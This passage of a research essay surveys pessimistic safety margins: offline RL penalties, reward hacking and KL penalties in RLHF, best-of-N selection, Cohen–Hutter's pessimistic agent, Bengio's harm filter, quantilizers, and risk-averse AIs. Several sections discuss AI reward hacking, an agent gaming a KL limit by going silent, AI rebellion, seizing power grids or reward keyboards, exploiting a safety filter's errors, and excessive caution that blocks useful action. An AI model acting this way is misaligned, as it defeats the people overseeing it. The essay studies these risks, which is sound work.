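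*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof for a single choice, which also explains the factor of two. The proof assumes that each action's penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate. If the best action's penalty is b, its estimate may be too low by as much as b, and the algorithm then subtracts another b, so its penalised value is at most 2b below its true value. The agent picks another action only if that action's penalised value is at least as high. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised value, so it falls short of the best action's true value by no more than 2b.

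The proof works only if the penalty covers the error for every action, in every situation and at every step, simultaneously. Jin and colleagues allow a small chance, such as 1%, that this fails. Covering most actions is not enough, because the action with the highest estimate tends to be one of the exceptions. With 1,000 actions and a penalty of one standard error, about 160 estimates would still be too high after the penalty. Valid penalties therefore grow with the number of actions, though slowly. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, Xiao and colleagues use a penalty of √(2 × ln(k/δ))/√n, where k is the number of actions, δ the accepted chance of failure and n the number of trials of the action. With δ at 1%, the penalty is 3.26/√n for two actions and 4.80/√n for 1,000.

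The record must also come from the environment where the agent will act. Jin and colleagues call this assumption minimal, and it is weaker than those of earlier theories, but it can still fail. A million records of driving on dry roads would make the penalties tiny, yet the agent would learn nothing from them about driving on ice. The guarantee does not cover unmodelled errors such as this difference between roads.

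Where the assumptions hold, the penalties shrink as the dataset grows. For a simple class of tasks, Jin and colleagues show that the bound on the shortfall roughly halves each time the dataset quadruples in size, provided the new data cover the states and actions that the best policy would lead to.

### A familiar action and a bold one

Suppose an agent has two actions and a penalty of 1/√n. The familiar action averages 1.0 over 10,000 records, so its penalised value is 1.0 − 0.01 = 0.99. The bold action averages 1.3, but over only 9 records, so its penalised value is 1.3 − 0.33 = 0.97 and the agent stays with the familiar one. If the bold action's average remains 1.3 while more records arrive, the choice soon changes:

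| Records of the bold action | Penalty | Penalised value | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.97 | Familiar (0.99) |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.98 | Familiar (0.99) |
| 11 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Bold |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.10 | Bold |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.29 | Bold |

The stricter penalty of 3.26/√n postpones the switch until the bold action has 96 records, but does not prevent it.

This penalty is a scaled margin applied to an action's value rather than to a load or a speed, and it is designed to shrink as data accumulates. The designer wants this if the bold action really is worth 1.3, because staying with the familiar one would lose 0.3 every time. If the bold action were worth only 0.9, more records would probably have shown it. The penalty stops the agent from acting on an estimate that is high only by chance. Stopping it from using new knowledge to take bolder actions would require a form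 of pessimism designed to persist as data accumulates.

The penalty also doesn't protect against outcomes missing from the record. Suppose the bold action also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that lowers the reward by 5,000. Its true value is then about 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than the familiar action's. But there is a 99.75% chance that 25 records contain no disaster. In that case, the agent sees an average near 1.3, subtracts 0.2 and chooses the worse action. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because with a penalty of 1/√n it holds only if results scatter modestly around their average.

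### Conservative Q-learning, MOPO and MOReL

The theory covers tasks that are simple enough to calculate a valid penalty for. Robots and games involve too many situations for that, so in 2020 several teams devised approximate penalties for neural networks.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes how the network learns its estimates. In ordinary Q-learning, a network learns Q, the total future reward to expect after taking an action in a given situation. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, which *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes as

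α × (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of recorded actions).

The sampled actions can be random, so training lowers the estimates for actions in general and raises those for actions in the record. The paper's main result is that suitable training of this kind gives estimates below the true values, which corrects the overestimation. The constant α (alpha) sets how strong the effect is.

With this penalty, the proportions in the record matter more than its size. In a simple case where each estimate can move freely and the rest of the loss is half the squared error, one round of training lowers an action's estimate by

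α × (its share of the sampled actions / its share of the record − 1).

If the algorithm samples two actions equally often and the bold one makes up 10% of the record, the bold action's estimate falls by 4α, whether the record holds 100 trials or a million. The penalty shrinks when people start to take the bold action more often, or when a designer lowers α. It therefore shrinks less automatically than a 1/√n penalty and leaves more of the decision to the designer.

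MOPO and MOReL instead apply pessimism to a learned model of the environment. Both train several neural networks on the record to predict what each action will lead to, and then train the agent inside the predicted world. In *MOPO* (2020), the agent's reward for each simulated step is

predicted reward − λ × u,

where u measures the uncertainty of the prediction and λ (lambda) is a constant. If the networks predict a reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 2, and λ is 1, the agent receives 8. The paper proves that the resulting agent can do about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. If u is zero everywhere, the agent recovers the best policy, so the pessimism vanishes entirely once the model is perfect.

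MOReL uses a threshold instead of MOPO's gradual penalty. It measures how far apart the networks' predictions are, and if the gap exceeds the threshold, the simulated run ends in a state called HALT with a large negative reward (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The agent therefore learns to stay where the networks agree. *MOReL* (2020) reported the best results at the time on standard simulated movement tasks and proved that no offline method could improve on its worst-case bound.

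These guarantees depend on u being at least as large as the model's real error. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO's designers estimated u with rules of thumb based on the spread of the networks' predictions. Networks trained on the same record can make the same mistake. Their predictions then agree, so the penalty is small where it should be large. Too much caution is also a problem. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the record includes an expert's actions.

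Newer methods have outperformed all three, mostly by making the pessimism more selective. MOBILE, published in 2023 and described in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), penalises uncertainty about the value of the next situation, whereas MOPO penalises uncertainty about the situation itself. If a robot is unsure where a ball will land but the landing spot doesn't affect its reward, MOBILE would not penalise the action. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, revise conservative Q-learning to learn from several recorded steps at a time. Their method makes the estimates less pessimistic, and on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning, it consistently beat earlier methods that use one step at a time.

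### Pessimism for language models

Developers of language models face the same selection problem. They commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns from a fixed set of human judgements, so it overrates some unusual answers. Training then shifts the language model toward those answers, and their quality falls while the score rises. Researchers call this reward hacking.

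The usual guard is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of an earlier reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook its author has kept up to date, describes it as the most popular choice in 2026 and adds that most alternatives disappear after a generation or so of research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for each token, which is a word or part of one, as roughly

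β × (ln of its probability under the trained model − ln of its probability under the reference model).

If training raises the probability of a word from 10% to 50%, the penalty for using that word is β × ln 5, or about 1.6β. This is a blunt kind of pessimism because the penalty is the same whether the reward model is right or wrong about the word.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model. They take an ordinary reward model, let it pick its favourite of 64 sampled answers to each prompt, and then train it further to minimise

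(average score of its favourites − average score of reference answers) + β × (error in predicting human judgements).

The reward model thus learns to mark down its own favourites, except where the human judgements support the high score. Xu and colleagues then trained small language models to summarise online posts, and a larger language model compared the results with summaries written by people. It preferred the trained model's summary this often:

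| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that occurred when the ordinary reward model was used without a KL penalty. But it barely improved on the usual method, which scored 40.2%, and combining pessimism with a KL penalty was worse than using either alone. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3%, and the best alternative scored 95.0%.

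The model that scored 40.8% had moved about twelve times as far from the reference model as the one that scored 40.2%, as measured by KL divergence. Xu and colleagues count this as a success, because it shows that the KL penalty rules out some good models. In terms of risk compensation, nearly all the benefit of the better-aimed guard went into letting the language model move further from the reference model rather than into better summaries.

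### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers can also apply pessimism after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out why more answers eventually do harm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best answers is at most about

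C/N + ε × √N.

Here C is large if the language model rarely writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.02, this comes to 0.71 for 16 answers, 0.32 for 64 and 0.65 for 1,024. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a good one, but also more likely to include a bad one with an inflated score.

Their alternative does not always take the top answer. It accepts answers at random, with a chance that rises in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, so one freak score can't settle the choice. Huang and colleagues prove that its performance never drops below a fixed level however many answers the model writes. They compared it with best-of-N using up to 8,192 answers per question. These are the changes in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative to the language model's accuracy without any selection:

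| Reward model, smallest to largest | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model but made no clear difference with the two largest. On two other tests, pessimistic selection had the higher average in six of eight comparisons, though many of the differences could be chance. The comparison somewhat favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best setting of its penalty but did not look for the best number of answers for best-of-N.

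Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the answer's score. On GSM8K, when they chose answers by the reward model's score alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

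The most striking result came from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems unlike the ones used to train the network. Picking the best of 512 answers with the reward model alone gave a correct answer 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer raised it to 22.1%. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line. Familiarity is a useful sign of quality when typical answers are decent, but the penalty would also count against an unusual answer that is better.

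In these experiments, larger networks predicted the reward model's responses with about half the error of simpler ones, but they gave slightly worse protection. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger networks also became good at predicting responses to unfamiliar answers, so the penalty no longer singled those answers out. This bears on whether pessimism will keep working as models improve.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

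Jin and colleagues proved that, for their simple class of tasks, no method can do much better than pessimism in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues accept the mathematics but reply that the worst case does not single out pessimism. They studied rules that choose the action with the highest value of

average + a/√n,

for a single choice among several actions. A negative a is pessimistic, zero takes the averages as they are, and a positive a is optimistic, so it favours actions with few records. All three kinds come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case, as long as a is not too large in either direction. The worst case depends on the least-tried action, and each rule can be badly wrong about that one.

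Which rule does better depends on the problem. Pessimism does well if the record covers at least one good action thoroughly, while optimism does well if it covers all the bad actions thoroughly, because the agent can then rule them out and try something else. Xiao and colleagues ran simulations with 100 actions and found cases where pessimism did better and cases where optimism did. They also proved that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem.

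There are still good reasons to prefer pessimism. Suppose the record covers five of ten actions thoroughly, and any five are equally likely. Judging by the performance bounds that Xiao and colleagues derived, optimism matches or beats pessimism for only one of the 252 possible sets, the one that contains the five worst actions. With just two actions, the odds are even. Real records also tend to favour pessimism, since doctors and drivers mostly do things that work reasonably well. People who care especially about disasters have a further reason for caution, because the comparison treats a missed opportunity and a harmful action as equal if they reduce the average reward by the same amount.

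The designer of a pessimistic agent has to decide how strong the penalty should be. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for a single repeated choice, no one strength is best for every record of past actions. If the best action makes up at least two-thirds of the record, a very large penalty works extremely well because it makes the agent copy the most common action. If the best action makes up only a sixth of the record, a penalty that large makes the agent ignore most of the information in the average rewards. The designer usually does not know which kind of record the agent has.

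### How designers set the penalty

The formulas for the ideal penalty contain quantities that nobody can observe, such as the reward model's true error. Designers therefore try several strengths and keep the one that scores best in tests. Yu and colleagues did this on GSM8K with 512 answers per question, and varied the weight on unfamiliarity from 0, which leaves only the reward model, to 1, which ignores it:

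| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 79.8% |

Here a strong penalty gave the best average score because the reward model was weak. Yu and colleagues expect the best penalty weight to be higher where the reward model is less reliable, so when a developer gets a better reward model and retunes the penalty, a smaller penalty will tend to give the best score. Huang and colleagues' results with larger reward models suggest the same. Even a penalty that does not fade by itself can therefore shrink each time someone retunes it.

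This does no harm for most everyday errors, since a good average means few of them, but tests can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose a designer compares a large penalty, which keeps the agent on the familiar action, with a small one, which leads it to take the bold action with the 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 5,000. In 1,000 test runs of each agent, there is a 90% chance that no disaster occurs. The cautious agent then averages about 1.0 and the bold one about 1.3, so the designer picks the small penalty, although the bold action's true average is only 0.8. A careful designer could add simulated disasters to the tests or set a minimum penalty before seeing any scores. Both would lower the average score on ordinary tests, which researchers generally use to rank methods.

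## Can an agent's pessimism be kept from fading as it learns?

A penalty based on stated error shrinks as an agent gathers data, so the agent acts more boldly. Researchers have proposed other designs in which some caution remains no matter what the agent learns. Most exist only as mathematics or small experiments.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers a large set of world models, each a complete account of what its actions lead to. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Before every action, the agent:

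1. keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until together they hold more than a fraction β (beta) of the probability;
2. scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts;
3. follows the plan with the highest score, or lets a mentor choose the action instead.

The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent tends to defer when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own best score, and always defers if every plan scores zero.

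In familiar situations this pessimism fades too. Cohen and Hutter prove that the models on the list come to predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour correctly, and that the chance of deferring falls towards zero. But the models' predictions can still differ for things nobody has tried.

Suppose the agent controls the crane from the earlier examples, and nobody has ever lifted more than 90 tonnes with it. In the true model, the cable holds up to about 100 tonnes. Another model, the trap model, makes the same predictions until a load exceeds 90 tonnes, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Every lift so far and every reading from a better scanner fits both models equally well, because they differ only in what follows a lift of more than 90 tonnes. This evidence therefore cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. While the trap model stays on the list, a 91-tonne lift scores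 zero, so the agent lifts less or asks the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove a general version of this. For any event that has not yet happened, the chance that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the trap model for that event. If w is 1 in 100,000 and β is 0.9999999, the chance is at most 1%. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognise it when it happens.

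The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent's set of models must include both the true model and the trap model. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory, and the theorem covers only events that a computer could detect within similar limits. Real rewards must never fall to zero, and the mentor must answer whenever the agent asks. Nobody could run this agent on a realistic task, because it would have to weigh too many models. Trap models for complicated events also tend to have a smaller w, so a given β protects less well against those events.

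The protection ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor safely lifts 91 tonnes, that disproves the trap model for loads above 90, and the agent may then lift 91 tonnes repeatedly. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. That is harmless here, but an agent could also take a risk every day that its mentor takes once a year.

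### Refusing actions above a harm limit

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning to build a filter that checks each action another system proposes. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which one, but the true chance of harm cannot exceed the highest estimate from any member.

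Since some theories are far-fetched, the filter keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. It refuses an action if any theory it has kept puts the chance of harm above a threshold. Suppose there are three theories, α is 0.05 and the threshold is 2%:

| Theory | Chance of harm | Probability now | After data that count against C | After data that C predicts as well as A |
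|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 1% | 30% | 9% | 7% |
| C | 15% | 10% | 1% | 13% |
| Highest chance among theories kept | | 15% | 1% | 15% |
| Decision | | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

The average chance of harm across the three theories is now 1.9%, so a filter that used the average would allow the action at once. The cautious filter blocks the action until the data make theory C improbable. If C and A predict the same observations, the data never will, and the filter keeps blocking the action, just as the crane's agent keeps refusing to lift 91 tonnes.

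Bengio and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, the true theory will probably never drop off the list, so the filter's bound will not be below the true chance of harm. For this to hold with 99% probability, α must be below 1% of the true theory's initial probability. If that initial probability is 1 in 1,000, α must be below 1 in 100,000, which leaves many far-fetched theories on the list. In the easier case, where the data are independent samples from an unchanging process, the true theory eventually outweighs all the others and the bound comes down towards the true chance of harm.

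The threshold limits the tail risk of each action and is the part of this design that stays constant. As the bound falls, the filter allows riskier actions, up to those whose true chance of harm equals the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated machine with ten possible actions, which exploded if an action earned too high a reward. Each run lasted up to 25 steps. The filter blocked almost everything when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it blocked little when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. At values of α in between, it did about as well as a filter based on the average of the theories. At a threshold of 10%, explosions were common even with a filter that used the true probabilities, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

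*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the harm bound, proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to explain the world rather than act in it. One practical obstacle is estimating the probabilities of so many theories quickly. Another is that the filter would have to use a trained network for these estimates, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

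### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design whose limit does not depend on the agent's beliefs. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose q is 0.01 and the base chance of a disastrous action is 1 in a million. At worst, the agent ranks every disastrous action in the top 1%. Those actions then make up 0.000001/0.01 of the top slice, so the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. In general, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts it formally,

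chance of any action ≤ its base chance/q.

This formula does not include the quality of the agent's forecasts. Better forecasts improve the ranking, so the top 1% contains better actions, and they may also help the agent recognise disasters and rank them low. But they cannot raise the chance of disaster above 1 in 10,000. A designer can still loosen the limit by choosing a smaller q, and at q = 0.0001 it is 1 in 100.

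According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that no other strategy does better within the same limit on expected cost. But quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires two consecutive steps, and people take each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, so they would cause the disaster once in a million tries. An agent that quantilizes whole plans with q at 0.01 keeps the risk to at most 1 in 10,000. If it quantilizes each step separately, the chance of each step may rise to 1 in 10, which raises the chance of disaster to 1 in 100.

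Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the designer wants a robot to hop forwards, but the score rewards it for leaning forwards. Agents trained to maximise the scores did badly on the real goals in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. However, quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of people only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, so the formal limit applied to them only approximately.

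A general-purpose quantilizer would need a base distribution that covers almost any situation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, suggests sampling from a generative model conditioned on a good result. The base distribution is then a learned model, so the limit is only as safe as what that model has learned.

### Limits on departure from a trusted policy

The KL penalty that developers apply to language models is also meant to keep an agent close to a trusted policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of

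ln(agent's probability of the action/base policy's probability of it).

A quantilizer with q at 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6. The reverse does not hold. An agent that only has to keep its KL divergence below 4.6 can make some actions far more than 100 times as likely, because the limit applies to the average. If the base chance of disaster is 1 in a million, these are the highest chances that each limit allows:

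| q | Quantilizer | Equivalent KL limit | Agent under the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 55% |

An agent would go this far only if disastrous actions had the highest scores, which is the case the limit is meant for. A KL limit does rule out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even this protection fails when the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. Suppose a trusted operator would never switch off an alarm, but the imitation gives that act a 1-in-1,000 chance because it cannot rule the act out. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the operator.

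More training data helps surprisingly little. An ideal imitator considers every possible hypothesis about how the operators behave and favours simple ones. Each hypothesis has a variant with an added clause saying that, after some event that has never happened, the operators do whatever earns the most reward. If the clause takes 20 bits to write down, the variant has about a millionth of the original's probability (1/2²⁰). Past data cannot count against the variant, because the event has not yet happened. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 2²⁰, or 13.9, over its whole life. As the record grows, the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe, which raises this divergence, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the increase is extraordinarily slow.

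Like the trap model in the crane example, this clause matches all past evidence and makes a difference only after something new happens. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the worst case, so the remaining doubt restrains it, whereas the KL-limited agent is compared with an average over hypotheses, so the same doubt gives it room to misbehave.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, and its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used up most of the KL limit early in the conversation. Staying silent then added almost no divergence, because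 the original model also gave silence a high probability once the conversation contained it.

A limit of 10 can make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher behaves like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. When another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts, it rated the original model's better than those produced under the limit of 10 in 85% of cases, and better than those produced under the limit of 20 in 89%. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a low average per word provides little reassurance.

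The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out. The argument also depends on the highest-reward strategies usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build.

A KL limit can also be too strict. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes base policies that become overconfident in situations far from the demonstrations. The KL divergence then grows towards infinity for any action other than the one the base policy favours, which disrupts training.

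Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a list of plausible models of the operator, chosen by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' filter, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose two models of a driver remain:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Steer | 30% | 30% | 30% |
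| Accelerate | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 10% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 90%, so the imitator asks a person for help the other 10% of the time. An agent with a limited KL divergence from this imitator can never accelerate. As long as the true model of the driver stays on the list, the agent also stays within that limit of the real driver. A long enough list makes this very likely. Requests for help become rare over time. But no one yet knows how to build such an imitator for a large language model. The obvious substitute is a group of separately trained networks, which Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to trust where a catastrophe is possible.

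### Training agents to avoid gambles

In 2026 several researchers proposed making caution part of what an AI wants. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, are concerned with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might rebel because it has little to lose. They suggest training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, and then paying them to cooperate. The value of wealth w would be

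u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how much the AI dislikes risk. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. Since u never exceeds 1, owning the universe is worth barely more than $1,000.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that its developers have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. Rebelling is worth 0.5, and a promise of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or slightly more than 0.5, so the AI cooperates. Given the same chances, an AI indifferent to risk would want about 98% of the universe (0.5/0.51) to cooperate. The AI's attitude to risk stays the same as it gets richer.

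However, this aversion applies to risks that the AI itself foresees, so better forecasts can remove its effect. If the AI becomes 99% sure that a rebellion would succeed and is 95% sure of being paid, cooperation is worth at most 0.95 and no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that developers could pay those AIs to reveal any misalignment and help make later ones safe.

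Forethought published the proposal, and a reader of its newsletter objected that risk-averse AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning a failed rebellion gives. The reply was that an AI paid to show evidence of misalignment would give a similar warning without the damage.

Too much risk aversion also causes problems. With α at 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. And because its cooperation can be bought for so little, a criminal could afford to bribe it too.

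In practice, developers can train this preference only on small gambles, but it has to hold when the stakes are enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes. The preference carried over only partly to much larger sums.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if the description were in front of them. They then tested the models on decisions in unfamiliar formats, such as dividing a budget freely. With the best version of the training, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training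 on gambles did as well or better. These figures somewhat overstate how well character training works, because they come from the best of twelve descriptions.

The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models favoured short-term rewards more than before. The tests used hypothetical choices, so they are only indirect evidence of what a powerful agent would do with a real chance to seize resources.

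Other methods train a language model to do better in its worst cases, usually at one fixed level of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes that level adjustable during use. This is convenient when some tasks are more dangerous than others, but it also lets an operator lower the level without retraining the model.

### Paralysis, dangerous inaction and drastic steps

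An agent that avoided every conceivable harm would do nothing. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this problem for AIs that must never break certain duties. If a rule forbids only acts certain to kill, the AI can still take terrible risks, but if it forbids any risk of killing, the AI can't take even small risks that most people accept.

Cohen and Hutter address this by having the agent ignore improbable models and defer to a mentor when it would otherwise be stuck. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, though they cannot say how long this takes. They also expect it to outperform a human mentor in practice. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that is at least 99% certain given the evidence, and they think people very often miss such patterns.

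This reply is reasonable for routine work but weaker for work that is valuable because it is new. The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent pessimistic enough to be very unlikely to cause the first disaster of some kind would also be very unlikely to produce the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor took the decisive step. Cohen and colleagues concede a similar limitation in their pessimistic imitator. They expect it to avoid catastrophe and do somewhat better than people, but not to reach the highest performance possible. Bengio and colleagues put excessive caution first among their unsolved problems.

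Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. In the exploding-machine experiment, a run ended if the filter refused every action, but a car on a motorway or a surgeon halfway through an operation cannot safely stop. A filter for such cases must also estimate the harm from stopping, and it needs a rule for when every option is above the threshold. *Absolutist AI* argues against always taking the smallest risk regardless of what is given up. A treatment that cures the patient but carries a 3.0% risk of death is clearly better than one that does nothing and carries a 2.9% risk. Cohen and Hutter's agent handles inaction more naturally, because it scores inaction by its worst case, like any other plan. But when every plan scores zero, the agent needs an immediate answer from its mentor.

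A fearful agent might also take drastic action to prevent what it fears, such as seizing control of a power grid so that nobody can switch it off. Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives some protection here, because seizing the grid would be unprecedented and the agent's trap model would give that action a score of zero. They make a similar argument about an agent seizing the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. The agent would still find it plausible that its reward depends on people being satisfied, in which case seizing the keyboard would earn little. They call this argument informal and ask for more rigorous reassurance. Bengio and colleagues' filter cannot start a drastic action, since it only refuses what another system proposes. A quantilizer rarely takes a drastic action if people rarely do.

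Most of these designs also depend on people behaving safely. Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor not to cause the disaster, and a single reckless act by the mentor that happens to end well sets a precedent. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 can multiply the risk in its base distribution by up to 100, so if people cause a disaster once in 1,000 tries instead of once in a million, the limit on the agent's risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. If designers keep updating the base distribution with the behaviour of people who have grown bolder because their own forecasts improved, that limit rises even though q stays the same.

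## What do bank capital rules show about buffers set by a bank's own models?

Since 2007, many large banks have used their own models to calculate how much shareholders' money they must hold against losses. A bank that reports lower risk may hold less and lend more, so it gains from underestimating risk as well as from measuring it better. Economists have compared the banks' estimates with later defaults and trading losses, which makes banking one of the best-documented cases of a safety margin that depends on estimates made by the people it restrains.

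### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other borrowing, and partly with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. Capital is the bank's safety margin because it absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank lends 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose all 8 and the bank can't repay its depositors in full. A bank takes more risk by lending more for each unit of capital, or by lending to riskier borrowers.

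The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the main international rules on bank capital, which its members turn into national law. Its *Risk-based capital requirements* set the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a weight that reflects its risk and adding up the results. A loan of 100 with a weight of 50% counts as 50 and needs 4 of capital.

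The first version of the rules, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, regardless of the company's financial health. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year, provided its supervisor approved the model. A formula converts this estimate into a weight and is designed to require enough capital that losses would exceed it in only one year in 1,000. The tail-risk budget therefore stays constant, like the crane owner's, while the buffer shrinks when the bank reports less risk.

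Suppose a bank has 8 of capital and 100 of loans at the full weight. A better model shows that these borrowers are unusually safe, and the formula gives them a weight of 40%. Each 100 of loans now needs only 3.2 of capital:

| Rule | Capital per 100 of loans | Loans that 8 of capital supports | Loss that uses up the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 100% | 8.0 | 100 | 8.0% of loans |
| Modelled weight of 40% | 3.2 | 250 | 3.2% of loans |
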